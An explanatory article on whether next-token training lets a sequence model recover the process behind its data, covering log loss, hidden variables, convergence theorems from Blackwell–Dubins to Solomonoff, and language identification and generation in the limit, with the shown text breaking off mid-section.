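# Whether enough training data lets a sequence model recover the process that generated the data

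## What recovering the generating process would mean

A sequence model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence, such as a series of musical notes, daily temperatures or words. The best-known sequence models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from a very large collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The generating process is whatever actually produced the sequences. For text, this includes the purposes and knowledge of the people who wrote most of the documents, as well as circumstances and mechanisms that nobody wrote down. The model is trained only on the sequences. Whether it must still recover the process behind them, given enough sequences, depends largely on what "recover" means.

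### The strong claim

In a March 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that a model trained to predict human text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that a model can only predict text well if it grasps "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that text is full of statistical regularities, and that to store them compactly a model needs to capture whatever in the world produces them, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote the text. He added that a model that had learned this much about people should be able to guess what a person of far greater ability would do, even though no such person exists. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

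In a conversation the same month with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, he put it slightly differently. According to *AI Opener*, NVIDIA's own account of the talk, he said the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In an edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he also calls the text "a projection of the world". A projection such as a shadow carries information about the object that casts it, but objects of different shapes can cast the same shadow.

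Writers on AI safety had developed a related argument, based on physics, the year before. With unlimited records of how a physical system develops from every possible starting condition, counting how often each outcome follows each condition would yield the true laws. A good theory would contain the same information in a much shorter form. Guessing the right physics would then be the same task as minimizing predictive loss, the penalty for poor predictions. The argument attributes any uncertainty that remained after all further observation and thought to randomness in the laws or, equivalently, to noise from hidden variables that are fundamentally unknowable.

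This argument requires records that cover every starting condition and describe each one completely. Text meets neither requirement. A page of text omits nearly everything about the situation in which its author chose each word. Most of the missing information was knowable, since the author often knew it. Treating it as noise does little harm if the aim is to predict text, but it leaves out a large part of the process that produced the text.

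### Next-token training and its loss

Suppose a reporter in a harbor town looks out of the window each morning and writes a short weather report. Each report opens "Harbor, 8 a.m.:" and the next word is either "rain" or "dry". A model receives an archive of these reports and nothing else. In training, the model takes the opening as its context (the part of the sequence so far) and returns a probability for each possible next word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word the reporter wrote, computes a penalty, and shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It repeats this at each position in the archive, without ever comparing anything in the model with the weather itself.

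Predicting one word at a time may look like too local a task to teach a model much about whole texts. Mathematically it is not. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines a model as a rule that takes any opening stretch of a sequence and returns probabilities for the next token. Applying the rule again and again gives the model's own distribution over entire sequences, by multiplication:

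Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here Q is the model distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". Conversely, every distribution over sequences arises from some set of next-token predictions. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the true distribution of text, and adds that models that generate passages of varying length must eventually stop, or some of the probability goes to texts that never end. A model with the right next-token probabilities throughout therefore also has the right probabilities for whole reports. If next-token training misses something about the reporter's world, the cause is not that the model predicts one token at a time.

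The usual penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit for a word to which the model gave probability 1/2, 2 bits for a word at 1/4, and zero for a word at probability 1. If the model gave probability zero to a word that then occurs, the loss is infinite, so training strongly discourages unfounded certainty. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, the losses on the individual words of a report add up to the loss on the whole report.

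What does a model gain by lowering this loss as far as it will go? Let P be the observed law, i.e., the probability distribution over the recorded sequences alone, with everything unrecorded averaged out. If sequences x come from P and the model predicts with Q, its average loss splits into two parts:

expected log loss = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

= −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

= H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

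The second line follows from the first by adding and subtracting Σ P(x) log P(x). H(P) is the entropy of the observed law. It measures how unpredictable the sequences are for someone who has the correct probabilities, and it does not depend on the model. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with Q when P is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P.

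Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. A model that predicts 0.5 for each side has a loss of exactly 1 bit per toss, whichever side comes up. The entropy of the coin is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.881 bits. The remaining 0.119 bits are the KL divergence, which is all that training can remove. A model that predicts 0.9 for heads is right about the direction of the bias but has a higher average loss, about 1.103 bits, because the 30% of tosses that land tails add more than 3 bits each. The average loss is lowest only at 0.7, so log loss favors the correct probability even over a more extreme prediction that picks the winning side just as often.

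For longer sequences, the divergence is a sum over positions, and the term at each position is an average over contexts, weighted by how often P produces them. If a model's predictions are off by one bit in a context that occurs once in a million sequences, the error adds one millionth of a bit to the average loss. In a context that P never produces, the model's predictions don't affect the loss.

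### The generating process, the observed law and the model distribution

The decomposition firmly supports only part of the strong claim. When the loss reaches its minimum, the model distribution equals the observed law on the contexts that occur. The convergence theorems address the conditions under which more data bring this about. The generating process enters the formula only through P, after the averaging.

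Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, keeps the three objects apart with some care. The full process gives the probability of the next token in light of both the text so far and the circumstances outside the text, among which Corielli counts the state of the world and the speaker's beliefs and goals. The text-only law averages over those circumstances. The model has a distribution of its own, which may or may not match the text-only law. In the terms used here these are the generating process (or, strictly, the part of it that fixes the next token), the observed law and the model distribution. If z stands for the hidden variables, the features of the generating process that the data do not record, the observed law follows from the full process by

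P(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, z) × P(z | context)

where the sum runs over all values of z. Corielli writes an integral, which allows z to vary continuously.

In the harbor town, z is the sky. Suppose the sky is dark on 75% of mornings and bright on the rest, and the reporter writes "rain" with probability 0.9 under a dark sky and 0.1 under a bright one. The formula then gives "rain" a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. From the archive alone, the first word of the report is indistinguishable from the biased coin in the earlier example. A model that predicts "rain" at 0.7 has a KL divergence of zero, and more reports of this kind cannot improve it. But a person who could see the sky would predict better, giving "rain" a probability of 0.9 on dark mornings and 0.1 on bright ones.

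The physics argument treated randomness and hidden noise as interchangeable descriptions of this leftover uncertainty. They are interchangeable for a model that only ever receives reports, but not for someone who wants to know how the reports were produced, because a reporter tossing a weighted coin is a very different process from a reporter looking at the sky.

The archive does not show the observed law directly either. It contains "rain" or "dry", never the number 0.7. Corielli stresses that a corpus consists of sequences that happened to occur, and a learner has to estimate the probabilities from them. To isolate the effect of averaging, Corielli assumes that this estimation is perfect. Any remaining gap between the model and the actual situation then comes from what the text leaves out, and neither a larger model nor longer training would close it.

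Formal work on language models generally aims to estimate the probability distribution of observed text, even where it assumes a hidden cause. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* defines the true law of a language as the relative frequency of each sequence among all passages of its length, which describes texts without reference to what produced them. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) does include a hidden cause. It models each document by first drawing a hidden context for the whole document and then drawing the words given that context. Its example is a scene set in a bar, where a predictor that uses only the last few words, and so misses the setting, may well continue with a "three course menu". But the paper still estimates the probability of the next word given the earlier words. The hidden context is used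 to describe how words far apart in a document are related, and success does not require anyone to identify it.

### Modeling the text and simulating the world

The physics argument led its proponents to call language models "simulators", and a long dispute followed over what the word implies. On the modest reading, the text itself develops over time. The text so far is the current state, the model supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next, and each sampled token is one step. On the ambitious reading, the model contains a representation of the world that produced the text, updates that representation as the world would change, and derives the next word from it. Defenders of the term meant the modest reading and complained that critics had attacked the ambitious one. The critics answered that many readers had drawn the ambitious conclusion, and that the modest reading rules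 out very little.

The mathematics of log loss supports the modest reading, in which the model learns how text continues, but doesn't determine how the model arrives at its probabilities. Weather forecasts can also be produced in different ways. National weather services divide the atmosphere into many cells and use physical equations to calculate how conditions in each one change over time. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and it forecasts without solving those equations. Both methods can forecast well, but GraphCast depends more on future weather behaving like past weather.

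Simulating the author doesn't help predict some texts. A hash function turns a passage into a short string of characters by a calculation that is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page prints the string first and the original passage after it. The author started with the passage, computed the string, and pasted the two in the opposite order. Writing such a page takes seconds, but predicting its second half from its first would require breaking the hash function. Predicting a text can therefore be much harder than generating it. Still, a good rule of thumb for predicting the output of a model that has had only next-token training is to ask what sort of writer most likely produced the text so far, and what that writer would put next. The rule is only weak evidence about how the model works internally.

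### Four grades of recovery

"Recovering the process" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much they demand.

In the least demanding sense, a model recovers the process if it makes the right predictions on sequences like the training data. On new reports from the same reporter under the same conditions, its probabilities must match the observed distribution on average. Log loss measures how closely they match. In the harbor town, a model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 after the usual opening fully meets this standard.

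A more demanding standard requires the right predictions in every context, including contexts that the training data could never have contained. Suppose the archive covers no eclipse, and someone gives the model a report that opens "Harbor, 8 a.m., total eclipse:". The observed law doesn't determine how the report should continue, because it assigns this opening a probability of zero, and probabilities conditional on such an event are undefined in standard probability theory. There is arguably still a right answer, namely what the reporter would have written during an eclipse, but only the generating process determines it. Predicting what Sutskever's person of extraordinary insight would write is a similar problem, because no such person contributed to the training data.

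Recovering the process could also mean finding the right hidden structure, in addition to making the right predictions. The model, or an investigator who studies the model or the data, would have to establish that the reports depend on a sky with two conditions, how often each occurs, and how the reporter's wording varies with them. The conditions' names do not matter, so "condition A" would do as well as "dark". Perfect prediction does not obviously require any of this, since a model can store the figure 0.7 with nothing inside it that corresponds to a sky, and other combinations of skies and habits of wording also average out to 0.7. If the observed law determines the hidden structure, unlimited data could settle what that structure is, and statisticians call it identifiable. Whether a particular trained model contains the structure is a separate question, which only an examination of that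 model can answer.

The last grade is to predict the effects of interventions correctly. An intervention sets a variable from outside, whereas ordinary prediction uses the value the variable happens to have. Anyone who reads "rain" in an ordinary report should raise the probability of a dark sky from 0.75 to about 0.96 (0.675 divided by 0.7). Suppose instead that an editor prints "rain" every day, whatever the reporter saw. The same word follows the same opening, but the probability of a dark sky stays at 0.75, because printing the word does not affect the weather. A complete table of how often each sky occurs with each word is enough to calculate the 0.96, but calculating the 0.75 for the editor's case also requires knowing that the sky influences the word and not the reverse.

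The order usually runs from less to more demanding, but there are exceptions. Suppose the archive also held a noon report for each day, and on some mornings, chosen by coin toss, the editor had printed "rain" regardless of the weather and marked the report. A model could then learn from the archive which word usually appears at noon after a marked morning report. It would correctly predict the effect of the editor's interference without modeling the weather.

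## When more data brings the predictions to the truth

A learner that correctly predicts new sequences from the same source has recovered the process in the weakest sense. Several theorems guarantee that a learner with enough data will make such predictions. They differ mainly in what they assume about the source and about the possibilities the learner considers before seeing any data.

### Merging with the true law

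Suppose the archive of harbor reports grows by one report a day forever. Before the first report, a learner has a probability distribution Q over all possible infinite archives. Each morning the learner conditions Q on the reports so far and predicts the rest. The reports follow the observed law P.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the two sets of forecasts come together under a single condition. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the result with two definitions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

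d(P, Q) = sup |P(D) − Q(D)|, over all events D

P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. In other words, the learner's prior gives positive probability to every event that has a positive chance of happening. If this holds, then with P-probability 1 the distance between the two forecasts shrinks to zero as the archive grows. This result is stronger than agreement about tomorrow's report, because the forecasts cover the entire remaining future, including events such as "the word 'rain' never appears again".

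The proof uses the ratio P(x₁, …, xₙ) / Q(x₁, …, xₙ), which compares how well the two distributions predicted the reports so far. Each new report multiplies the ratio by P(next | past) / Q(next | past). Absolute continuity ensures that the ratio settles at a finite, nonzero value on almost every archive that P produces. Once it has settled, each new factor is close to 1, so the two distributions must give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next.

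Absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) states the theorem in both directions, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves the converse for sequences of zeros and ones. The condition is also easy to violate. Suppose "rain" appears each morning with probability 0.7, independently of other mornings, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over all rates between 0 and 1. After r rainy reports out of n, it predicts rain with probability (r + 1) / (n + 2), which approaches 0.7. But its prior gives probability zero to any single rate, and so to the event that the long-run share of rainy reports is exactly 0.7. That event is certain under P, yet no finite amount of data can raise the learner's probability for it above zero. The learner and P therefore never merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, even though their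 forecasts for tomorrow, or for any fixed number of days, become almost identical. Absolute continuity can thus fail without harming the predictions that anyone would actually use.

The meaning of the theorem also depends on what P represents. Blackwell and Dubins were both Bayesians, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) interprets the theorem from their point of view. P is then the belief of one forecaster, who is certain that a second forecaster will come to agree, provided the second has not ruled out anything the first thinks possible. Absolute continuity is a natural requirement on this reading, but the theorem only describes what the first forecaster expects, and both forecasters could be wrong. P must be the law that actually produces the data for the theorem to be a result about reaching the truth.

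### Averaging over a list of hypotheses

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to write down a list of hypotheses, finite or countably infinite, and give each a positive weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) works through this case. If hypothesis i gives sequence x the probability Pᵢ(x) and has weight wᵢ, the learner predicts with the average

Q(x) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(x)

If the true law P is on the list with weight w, then Q(x) is at least w × P(x) for every sequence, because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knew P by at most log₂(1/w) bits. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about the harbor reports, the limit is about 10 bits in total, however long the archive grows. The average excess loss per report therefore approaches zero as reports accumulate.

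This argument does not assume that the reports are independent or that the climate is stable. It also does not need identifiability, as *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* stresses. The list may include both the reporter who looks at the sky and the one who tosses a weighted coin, and the average predicts equally well whichever is true. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* makes the general point that good prediction does not require finding the correct distribution first.

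A trained network has one set of weights, and in that respect it resembles a single chosen hypothesis more than an average over many. A learner that follows the principle of minimum description length (MDL) also chooses one hypothesis, the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* proves that this learner's predictions also converge to the truth if the true law is on the list of hypotheses, although the proof is considerably harder than the one for averages.

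### Solomonoff's bound

Which hypotheses should go on the list? Ray Solomonoff, who began this line of work in 1960, included every law that a computer program can express. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, defines the resulting average by imagining a universal computer that receives random bits as its program. The probability of a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x, which is a sum over programs:

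Q(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program), over all programs whose output begins with x

A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum, and each additional bit halves the contribution. Solomonoff adjusts the total slightly because some programs stop printing without ever finishing. If the shortest program for the true law has K bits, the law's weight in the average is about 2^(−K).

For sequences of zeros and ones, this gives a limit on the learner's errors over all time:

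Σ E[(Q(1 | past) − P(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

where the sum runs over every step and E is the average over sequences from P. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows how it follows from the KL divergence. Since Q(x) is at least about 2^(−K) × P(x), the total divergence is at most K bits, or K × ln 2 in natural units. At each step, the squared difference between the two probabilities is at most half the divergence for that step. Adding up the steps gives the bound, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language.

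Suppose the true law takes a program of 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text. The total expected squared error is then at most 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. A squared error of 0.01 means the learner's probability is off by 0.1. The expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most about 34,700 steps (347 / 0.01), even if the sequence continues forever. If the source is deterministic, the program's length, K, also limits the total number of wrong guesses, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains. If the source is random, even a forecaster who knows the true law keeps making mistakes, and Hutter shows that the number of additional mistakes Solomonoff's method makes grows only as the square root of the number that forecaster makes.

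The bound allows the 34,700 bad steps to occur at any point. A source might print one pattern for a million symbols and then switch to another. Its shortest program has to include both patterns and the time of the switch, and the total error allowed by the bound includes the learner's errors at the switch. Solomonoff gives a similar example, in which someone asks a system about algebra until its errors are small and then asks about linguistics. The errors rise again because a source that can answer both kinds of question needs a longer program than one that can answer only algebra questions.

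The guarantee also covers only the sequence that the learner sees. Like the average log loss, it leaves out contexts that the source never produces. No computer can run the method exactly, because calculating Q(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, and no general procedure can tell them from programs that never print anything. Approximations get closer to the right value with more computing time, but nobody can calculate how close they are.

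The bound also depends on the choice of programming language, because K counts bits in one particular language. Translating a program into another language may require an interpreter of many thousands of bits. That hardly matters for an infinite sequence, but in practice the interpreter can be much larger than a 1,000-bit source. Solomonoff saw this dependence as an opportunity, since a researcher can build existing knowledge into the language by giving short names to useful concepts. The bound becomes much tighter if the researcher guesses correctly which concepts are useful.

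### When the true law is outside the model class

Real training searches a much smaller set of models. If that set includes the observed law, ordinary next-token training has a strong guarantee. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state it for a finite class of models trained on n independent sequences. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions over whole sequences differ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the trained model and the truth is at most 2 ln(number of models / δ) / n, regardless of sequence length. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, a million documents and δ = 0.01, that comes to about 0.0014. If documents are scored from 0 to 1 on any quality, such as coherence or correctness, the average score of the model's documents is then at most about 0.04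 lower than that of real ones.

Classes of real networks are infinite, but similar results hold for them. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It shows that the number of examples needed to learn chains of reasoning grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of layers, and only logarithmically with the length of the sequences. The result assumes that some transformer of the given size reproduces the chains exactly, and it does not address how to find that transformer.

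If no model in the class is right, more data may not bring the predictions to the truth. Suppose a model predicts each symbol in the sequence 110110110… from only the symbol before it. After a 0 the next symbol is always 1, which the model learns to predict with certainty. After a 1 the next symbol is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the best the model can do is give each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Two thirds of the symbols are 1s, so the average loss stays at about 0.67 bits per symbol however long the sequence gets, even though the sequence contains no randomness. A model that uses the previous two symbols soon learns to predict every symbol with certainty, and its loss falls to zero.

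As the data grows, log-loss training generally approaches the model in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the observed law. In this example, that model is a poor generator. It completes each block of three symbols correctly with probability 1/4, so it gets ten blocks in a row right about once in a million attempts.

Training to minimize log loss does not always find the best generator in the model class. Suppose that one document in 1,000 belongs to a rare kind, recognizable from its first line, and that documents are 10,000 tokens long. Model A is exactly right about ordinary documents but has an excess loss of 1 bit per token on the rare kind, so its average excess loss is 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 bits per document. Model B is slightly wrong about everything, with an excess loss of 0.0009 bits per token, or 9 bits per document. B has the lower log loss, but A writes perfect documents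 999 times out of 1,000. B's small errors, if they are spread evenly, accumulate until someone who knew the true distribution could tell most of its documents from real ones.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow with sequence length. In their examples, the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the truth, while next-token training with log loss picks a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε² times the sequence length, up to the maximum possible distance. More data does not help, because training already picks the model with the lowest log loss. A different method, which compares models on whole sequences and limits the penalty for any one sequence, picks a model whose distance from the truth is within a constant factor of the best model's. But it requires a search that is impractical for large classes, and they give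 evidence that no fast method can do nearly as well in general.

The paper also proves a broader negative result for every method that fits a model position by position, whatever loss it uses. This result has limited practical weight because its proof uses a case where the best model's error is exponentially small in the sequence length, so multiplying the error by the length still leaves it tiny. The paper lists finding a stronger example as an open question. The result for log loss does not have this weakness, but how much it matters for large language models depends on how far the best available network is from the true distribution of text, which nobody can measure directly.

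### One history of the world

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date. A stationary process is ergodic if the long-run frequencies in a single history equal its probabilities. Some very simple stationary processes are not ergodic.

Suppose the harbor newspaper tosses a fair coin to choose between two applicants and employs the winner forever. Each morning, independently of the others, one applicant would write "rain" with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The probability that the first report will be "rain" is 0.5, but the share of rainy reports in the archive will approach either 0.7 or 0.3 rather than 0.5. A learner that considers both applicants possible soon works out which one was hired and predicts accordingly. Its forecasts merge with the true probabilities, as implied by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which applies here because it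 does not assume ergodicity. The learner cannot discover from this archive that the other applicant had an equal chance of getting the job. To learn that, it would need archives from many newspapers that hired in the same way.

A large collection of text is in some respects a single history. Billions of documents reflect the same wars, inventions and spelling reforms, any of which might have turned out differently. Corielli notes that treating frequencies in a corpus as stable facts about the process behind it relies on ergodic-type assumptions, and describes real archives as only partly ergodic. Having only one history does little harm to predictions about the next document from that history, but it weakens the claim that a model of the corpus has learned how probable that history was.

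Ergodicity may also take a long time to show. If the newspaper replaces its reporter every ten years or so, again by coin toss, the long-run share of rainy reports approaches 0.5, but ten years of daily reports will mostly reflect one person's habits. Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, find a similar effect for Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. As the number of tokens grows, the error on the training sequence falls at the best possible rate, but the error on a new sequence has an additional term that depends on how quickly the influence of the chain's starting state fades.

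### No method predicts every ergodic process

*Forecasting for stationary binary time series* (2007) traces to the information theorist Thomas Cover the question of whether one method can learn to predict any source known only to be stationary and ergodic. Cover posed it in two forms in 1975. In the backward form, the day to predict stays fixed, and the learner receives more and more of the past leading up to it. Donald Ornstein published a method for this form in 1978. Its estimates converge to the correct probability with probability 1 for every such process with finitely many symbols. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (2008) presents a later method by Gusztáv Morvai that does the same for sequences of zeros and ones.

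In the forward form, which is closer to ordinary forecasting, the learner starts at some date and must predict each new symbol as the record grows. David Bailey proved in his 1976 thesis that no method always succeeds at this, and Boris Ryabko published a proof in 1988. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (2007) states that for any forecasting method, there is a stationary and ergodic process of zeros and ones on which the method's errors do not go to zero. The paper builds this process from a Markov chain with infinitely many states, and a simplified version with three symbols shows the idea.

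A light moves on a ladder with infinitely many rungs. Every second it either climbs one rung or drops to the floor, each with probability 1/2. Each rung is permanently red or blue, and an observer sees the color of the current rung, or the floor. Once it has settled into its long-run behavior, the process is stationary and ergodic. After the first drop, the observer always knows which rung the light is on by counting. But when the light reaches a rung higher than any before, the observer has never seen the color of the next one up. The true probability that red comes next is 1/2 if that rung is red and 0 if it is blue, so any probability the observer announces is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. If fair coin tosses determine the colors, any prediction method will make errors of at least 1/4 at about half of the new rungs or more. Therefore, for any method, there is at least one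 fixed coloring on which it makes such errors infinitely often.

These errors become rare. In a million seconds the light reaches only about twenty different rungs, so nearly all of the observer's forecasts concern rungs whose next color is already known. The average error therefore goes to zero. Bailey's thesis showed that, for all stationary and ergodic processes, there are methods whose errors, averaged over the record so far, converge to zero with probability 1. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* also describes methods that make forecasts only at moments they select. An observer who is allowed to skip the forecast at each new rung can forecast reliably at the others.

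Training loss is an average of this kind, so it can approach its minimum while the model still fails, less and less often, in situations new to it.

The guarantee for lists of hypotheses can't cover every coloring of the ladder, because there are uncountably many ways to color infinitely many rungs and no prior can give positive weight to all of them. If a short program determines the colors, Solomonoff's method will eventually predict them, including on rungs that the light has not yet reached. Stationarity and ergodicity alone don't guarantee that such a program exists.

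Prediction becomes harder when the class is widened to include every process that some stationary predictor eventually forecasts well, since many of these processes are not stationary themselves. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) show that no single method can match the good predictors for all of them, in a paper titled *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible*.

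### Identifying a language and generating from it

The theorems so far concern probabilities. An older line of research deals with the simpler problem of learning which strings belong to a language. Here a language is just a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English, and the learner knows a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. A teacher presents strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, and must eventually present every string in it. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the true language. It receives no examples of invalid strings and is never told whether its guesses are correct. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

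In 1967 Mark Gold proved that for many lists of candidate languages, including fairly simple ones, no learner can be guaranteed to identify the true language from examples alone. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a version of the proof that uses integers in place of sentences. Suppose the candidates include the set of all integers and, for each number s, the set of integers from −s upward. The teacher counts upward from 0 until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". If the learner never does, the teacher continues forever, and the learner fails to identify the true language, which is "from 0 upward". If the learner does make that guess, the teacher presents −1 and resumes counting upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then presents −2, and so on. A learner that always makes the expected guess will eventually see every integer, so the true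 language is the set of all integers and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages avoid this problem. Each language on the list must have a finite set of telltale strings, and no candidate that lies strictly inside that language may contain all of them. Once the learner has seen the telltale strings, it can guess that language without risking a guess that is too large. The set of all integers has no such strings in Gold's setting, because any finite collection of integers also fits inside the smaller set "from −s upward" for some s.

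Every finite list of languages meets Angluin's condition, but even then no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a list of two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. The learner can guess the even-length language until an odd-length string appears and then switch. The learner will eventually be right, but if the true language contains all strings, the teacher can present any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one.

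Kleinberg and Mullainathan then change the task. Instead of naming the language, the learner only has to produce new strings, all of which must belong to the true language from some point on. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, against any teacher. With the integers, this is almost trivial, because any number larger than those already shown is valid whichever candidate is true. In general, the algorithm keeps a sequence of provisional languages that fit the examples so far and moves to smaller ones as it learns more, so that its output eventually falls inside the true language. For a finite list, a number of examples known in advance is enough.

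A system can therefore endlessly produce new, correct sentences without ever identifying the language. So fluent output is weak evidence that a model has recovered the language's rules, let alone the process that produced the training text.

To avoid invalid strings, the algorithm may retreat to ever narrower parts of the language, much as the learner of integers never needs to produce a negative number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether some other algorithm could avoid invalid strings and still cover the whole language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that for most lists this is impossible, at least for a broad class of generators that includes next-token models. A next-token model can produce a given string only if no token in it has probability zero, which can be checked token by token. If the model's possible outputs matched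 the language exactly, this check would reveal which strings belong to the language, and a learner could then identify it. Such a model therefore can't exist for lists where identification is impossible. For those lists, a generator that covers everything valid must also produce something invalid, which Kalavasis et al. treat as a form of hallucination.

Under the strict definitions behind this result, a model fails if it can produce even one invalid string, however improbable. Standard language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so by these definitions they already have complete breadth and are never free of invalid output. The theorem does not establish how much probability a model must give to invalid strings, which is what users would notice. If the learner also receives examples of strings outside the language, it can avoid invalid output and cover the whole language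 for any countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback after the main training can provide such examples, because it marks some outputs as wrong.

### Learning from random examples

Gold's teacher chooses the order of the examples to mislead the learner. Linguists have often cited his theorem as evidence that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A common reply is that parents don't behave like this teacher. If strings arrive at random, the absence of a string can be informative. Suppose the set of all integers comes with a known distribution in which half of all draws are negative. If that set were the true language, the chance of thirty draws without a negative number would be about one in a billion, so a learner who sees thirty such draws can be very confident that the true language is something else.

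The impossibility remains, however, even when the strings are independent random draws, as in the work of Kalavasis and colleagues, who take this setting from a 1988 paper by Angluin. This is because the learner knows nothing about the distribution, which might make negative numbers so rare that their absence from any given amount of data means little. But Angluin also shows in that paper that if the true distribution belongs to a suitable family of distributions that a computer can list and approximate, the learner can identify a far wider range of languages than Gold's theorem allows.

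Solomonoff's framework makes the same kind of assumption. Solomonoff extends his bound from one long sequence to an unordered collection of strings. A main application is learning a grammar from example sentences. If a program of k bits describes the true source, the expected squared error, summed over every symbol of every string, is less than k × ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program, this bound is about 693. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi applied the same approach to children's language learning. They argued that an ideal learner who hears only ordinary speech, with no corrections, can learn to predict it and to judge which sentences are grammatical, as long as the process that generates the speech is computable. This learner has an advantage over Gold's because it uses probabilities, which let it treat the absence of a sentence as evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical.

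## Variables that were never recorded

In the harbor town, even a model that has perfectly learned the distribution of the recorded data predicts worse than a person who can see the sky. Information theory gives the exact size of the difference.

### The cost of an unseen variable

A context is sufficient with respect to a hidden variable Z if learning Z would not change the prediction:

P(next | context, z) = P(next | context)

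for every value z that is possible in that context. Corielli treats this as the condition for a text-only prediction to be useful in the situation at hand. A context can be sufficient without revealing Z. If the reporter wrote "rain" with the same probability under every sky, the usual opening would be sufficient, and readers would learn nothing about the weather.

Now compare two forecasters who both have the correct probabilities. One sees the context and Z, and the other sees only the context. On each token, the second forecaster's extra loss is log P(next | context, z) − log P(next | context). Averaging over contexts, values of Z and next tokens gives

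average extra log loss = Σ P(context, z, next) log [P(next | context, z) / P(next | context)]

= H(next | context) − H(next | context, Z)

= I(next; Z | context)

The two H terms measure the average uncertainty about the next token given only the context and given both the context and Z. Their difference, I, is the conditional mutual information between the next token and Z given the context. For each context and value of Z, the sum over next tokens is a KL divergence. I averages these divergences, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if every context that occurs is sufficient.

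In the harbor town, the first term is 0.881 bits, the entropy of a prediction of 0.7. Someone who sees the sky gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, with an entropy of 0.469 bits either way. The missing information about the sky therefore adds 0.41 bits per report to the model's loss, almost half of the total.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) generalizes the formula to predictors that can tell some states of the world apart but treat others as the same. Their extra loss is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the state of the world, given the context and whatever the predictor distinguishes. A text-only predictor is the special case that distinguishes nothing beyond the context. Dalla Riva assumes that contexts are independent of the state of the world, so earlier text never provides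 evidence about it, but the formula doesn't need this assumption.

### An ideal predictor in the wrong regime

An average such as 0.41 bits can hide large errors in particular cases. Corielli shows this with a source that produces 0s and 1s and switches between two regimes. Each symbol is the opposite of the one before in the alternating regime, and is decided by a fair coin in the coin regime. The source stays in its current regime from one symbol to the next with a fixed probability above 1/2, and the data don't include which regime it is in.

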